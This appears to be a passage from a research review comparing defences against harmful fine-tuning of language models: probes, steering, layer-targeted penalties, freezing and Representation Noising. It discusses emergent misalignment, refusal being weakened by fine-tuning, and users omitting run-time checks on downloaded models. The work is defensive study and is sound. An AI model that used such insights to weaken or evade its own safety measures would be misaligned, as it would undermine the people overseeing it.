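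Probes may still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues trained new probes after reasoning fine-tuning had weakened refusal, and these still separated harmful from harmless requests with about 98% accuracy. However, the harmless requests came from Alpaca, so differences in vocabulary may explain much of that accuracy. Lee and colleagues' original probes also made many mistakes after harmful fine-tuning. A provider could avoid this problem by reading the activations of the untouched original model, but it would then have to run two models. No run-time check protects a downloaded model, because the user can leave the check out.

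Steering the activations back toward safety has worked less well. Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction to the damaged layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but this restored little refusal. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that steering emergently misaligned models after training gave a worse balance between safety and performance on the narrow task than applying their penalty during training. Steering also has to be applied to every request, whereas the penalty adds no computation once training ends.

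### Does choosing the layers beat a matched control?

For most of these methods, nobody has tested whether the chosen layers work better than others. LARF comes closest, because its layer-by-layer comparison changed only where the activations came from. But that comparison measured how well each layer's activations identified damaging examples, not whether filtering at layer 13 protects a model better than filtering at another layer. The protection was also usually small.

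Zhu and colleagues compared bands of layers of different widths around the same part of the network. Their 7B result shows that adding layers can make the penalty less effective. A matched control would penalise five layers elsewhere, such as layers 5 to 9, where some ratios were also high. If that protected the model just as well, the procedure for choosing layers would have added little.

*BLOCK-EM* makes one comparison between layers, in which repeating the whole procedure at layer 32 prevented much less misalignment than at layer 20. The autoencoder for layer 32 came from the base version of Llama rather than the chat version, so its features may have been a poorer fit. Layer 32 is also the last layer, so the comparison doesn't show that layer 20 is better than layer 12 or 16. The evidence for choosing particular features is much stronger than the evidence for choosing layer 20.

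By this standard, freezing has the best evidence that location matters, at least against attacks with few harmful examples.

Targeted methods can also be compared with methods that don't choose layers, such as penalising the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' output probabilities. This penalty discourages any change in behaviour, wherever in the network it starts. In the emergent misalignment experiments, it interfered with the narrow task more than blocking features did, for a similar reduction in misalignment. The result favours a targeted penalty, but the two methods differ in much more than the choice of layer.

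Representation Noising, a 2024 method by Rosati and colleagues, acts on all layers before the model's release. It tries to remove, at every depth, the information about harmful content that later fine-tuning would exploit. This addresses the weakness found in the other experiments, where fine-tuning could still change other parts of the model when only one band or a few features were protected. A direct test would apply the same noise to every layer of one model, a selected band in a second and an equally wide band elsewhere in a third, then repeat the same harmful fine-tuning on all three.
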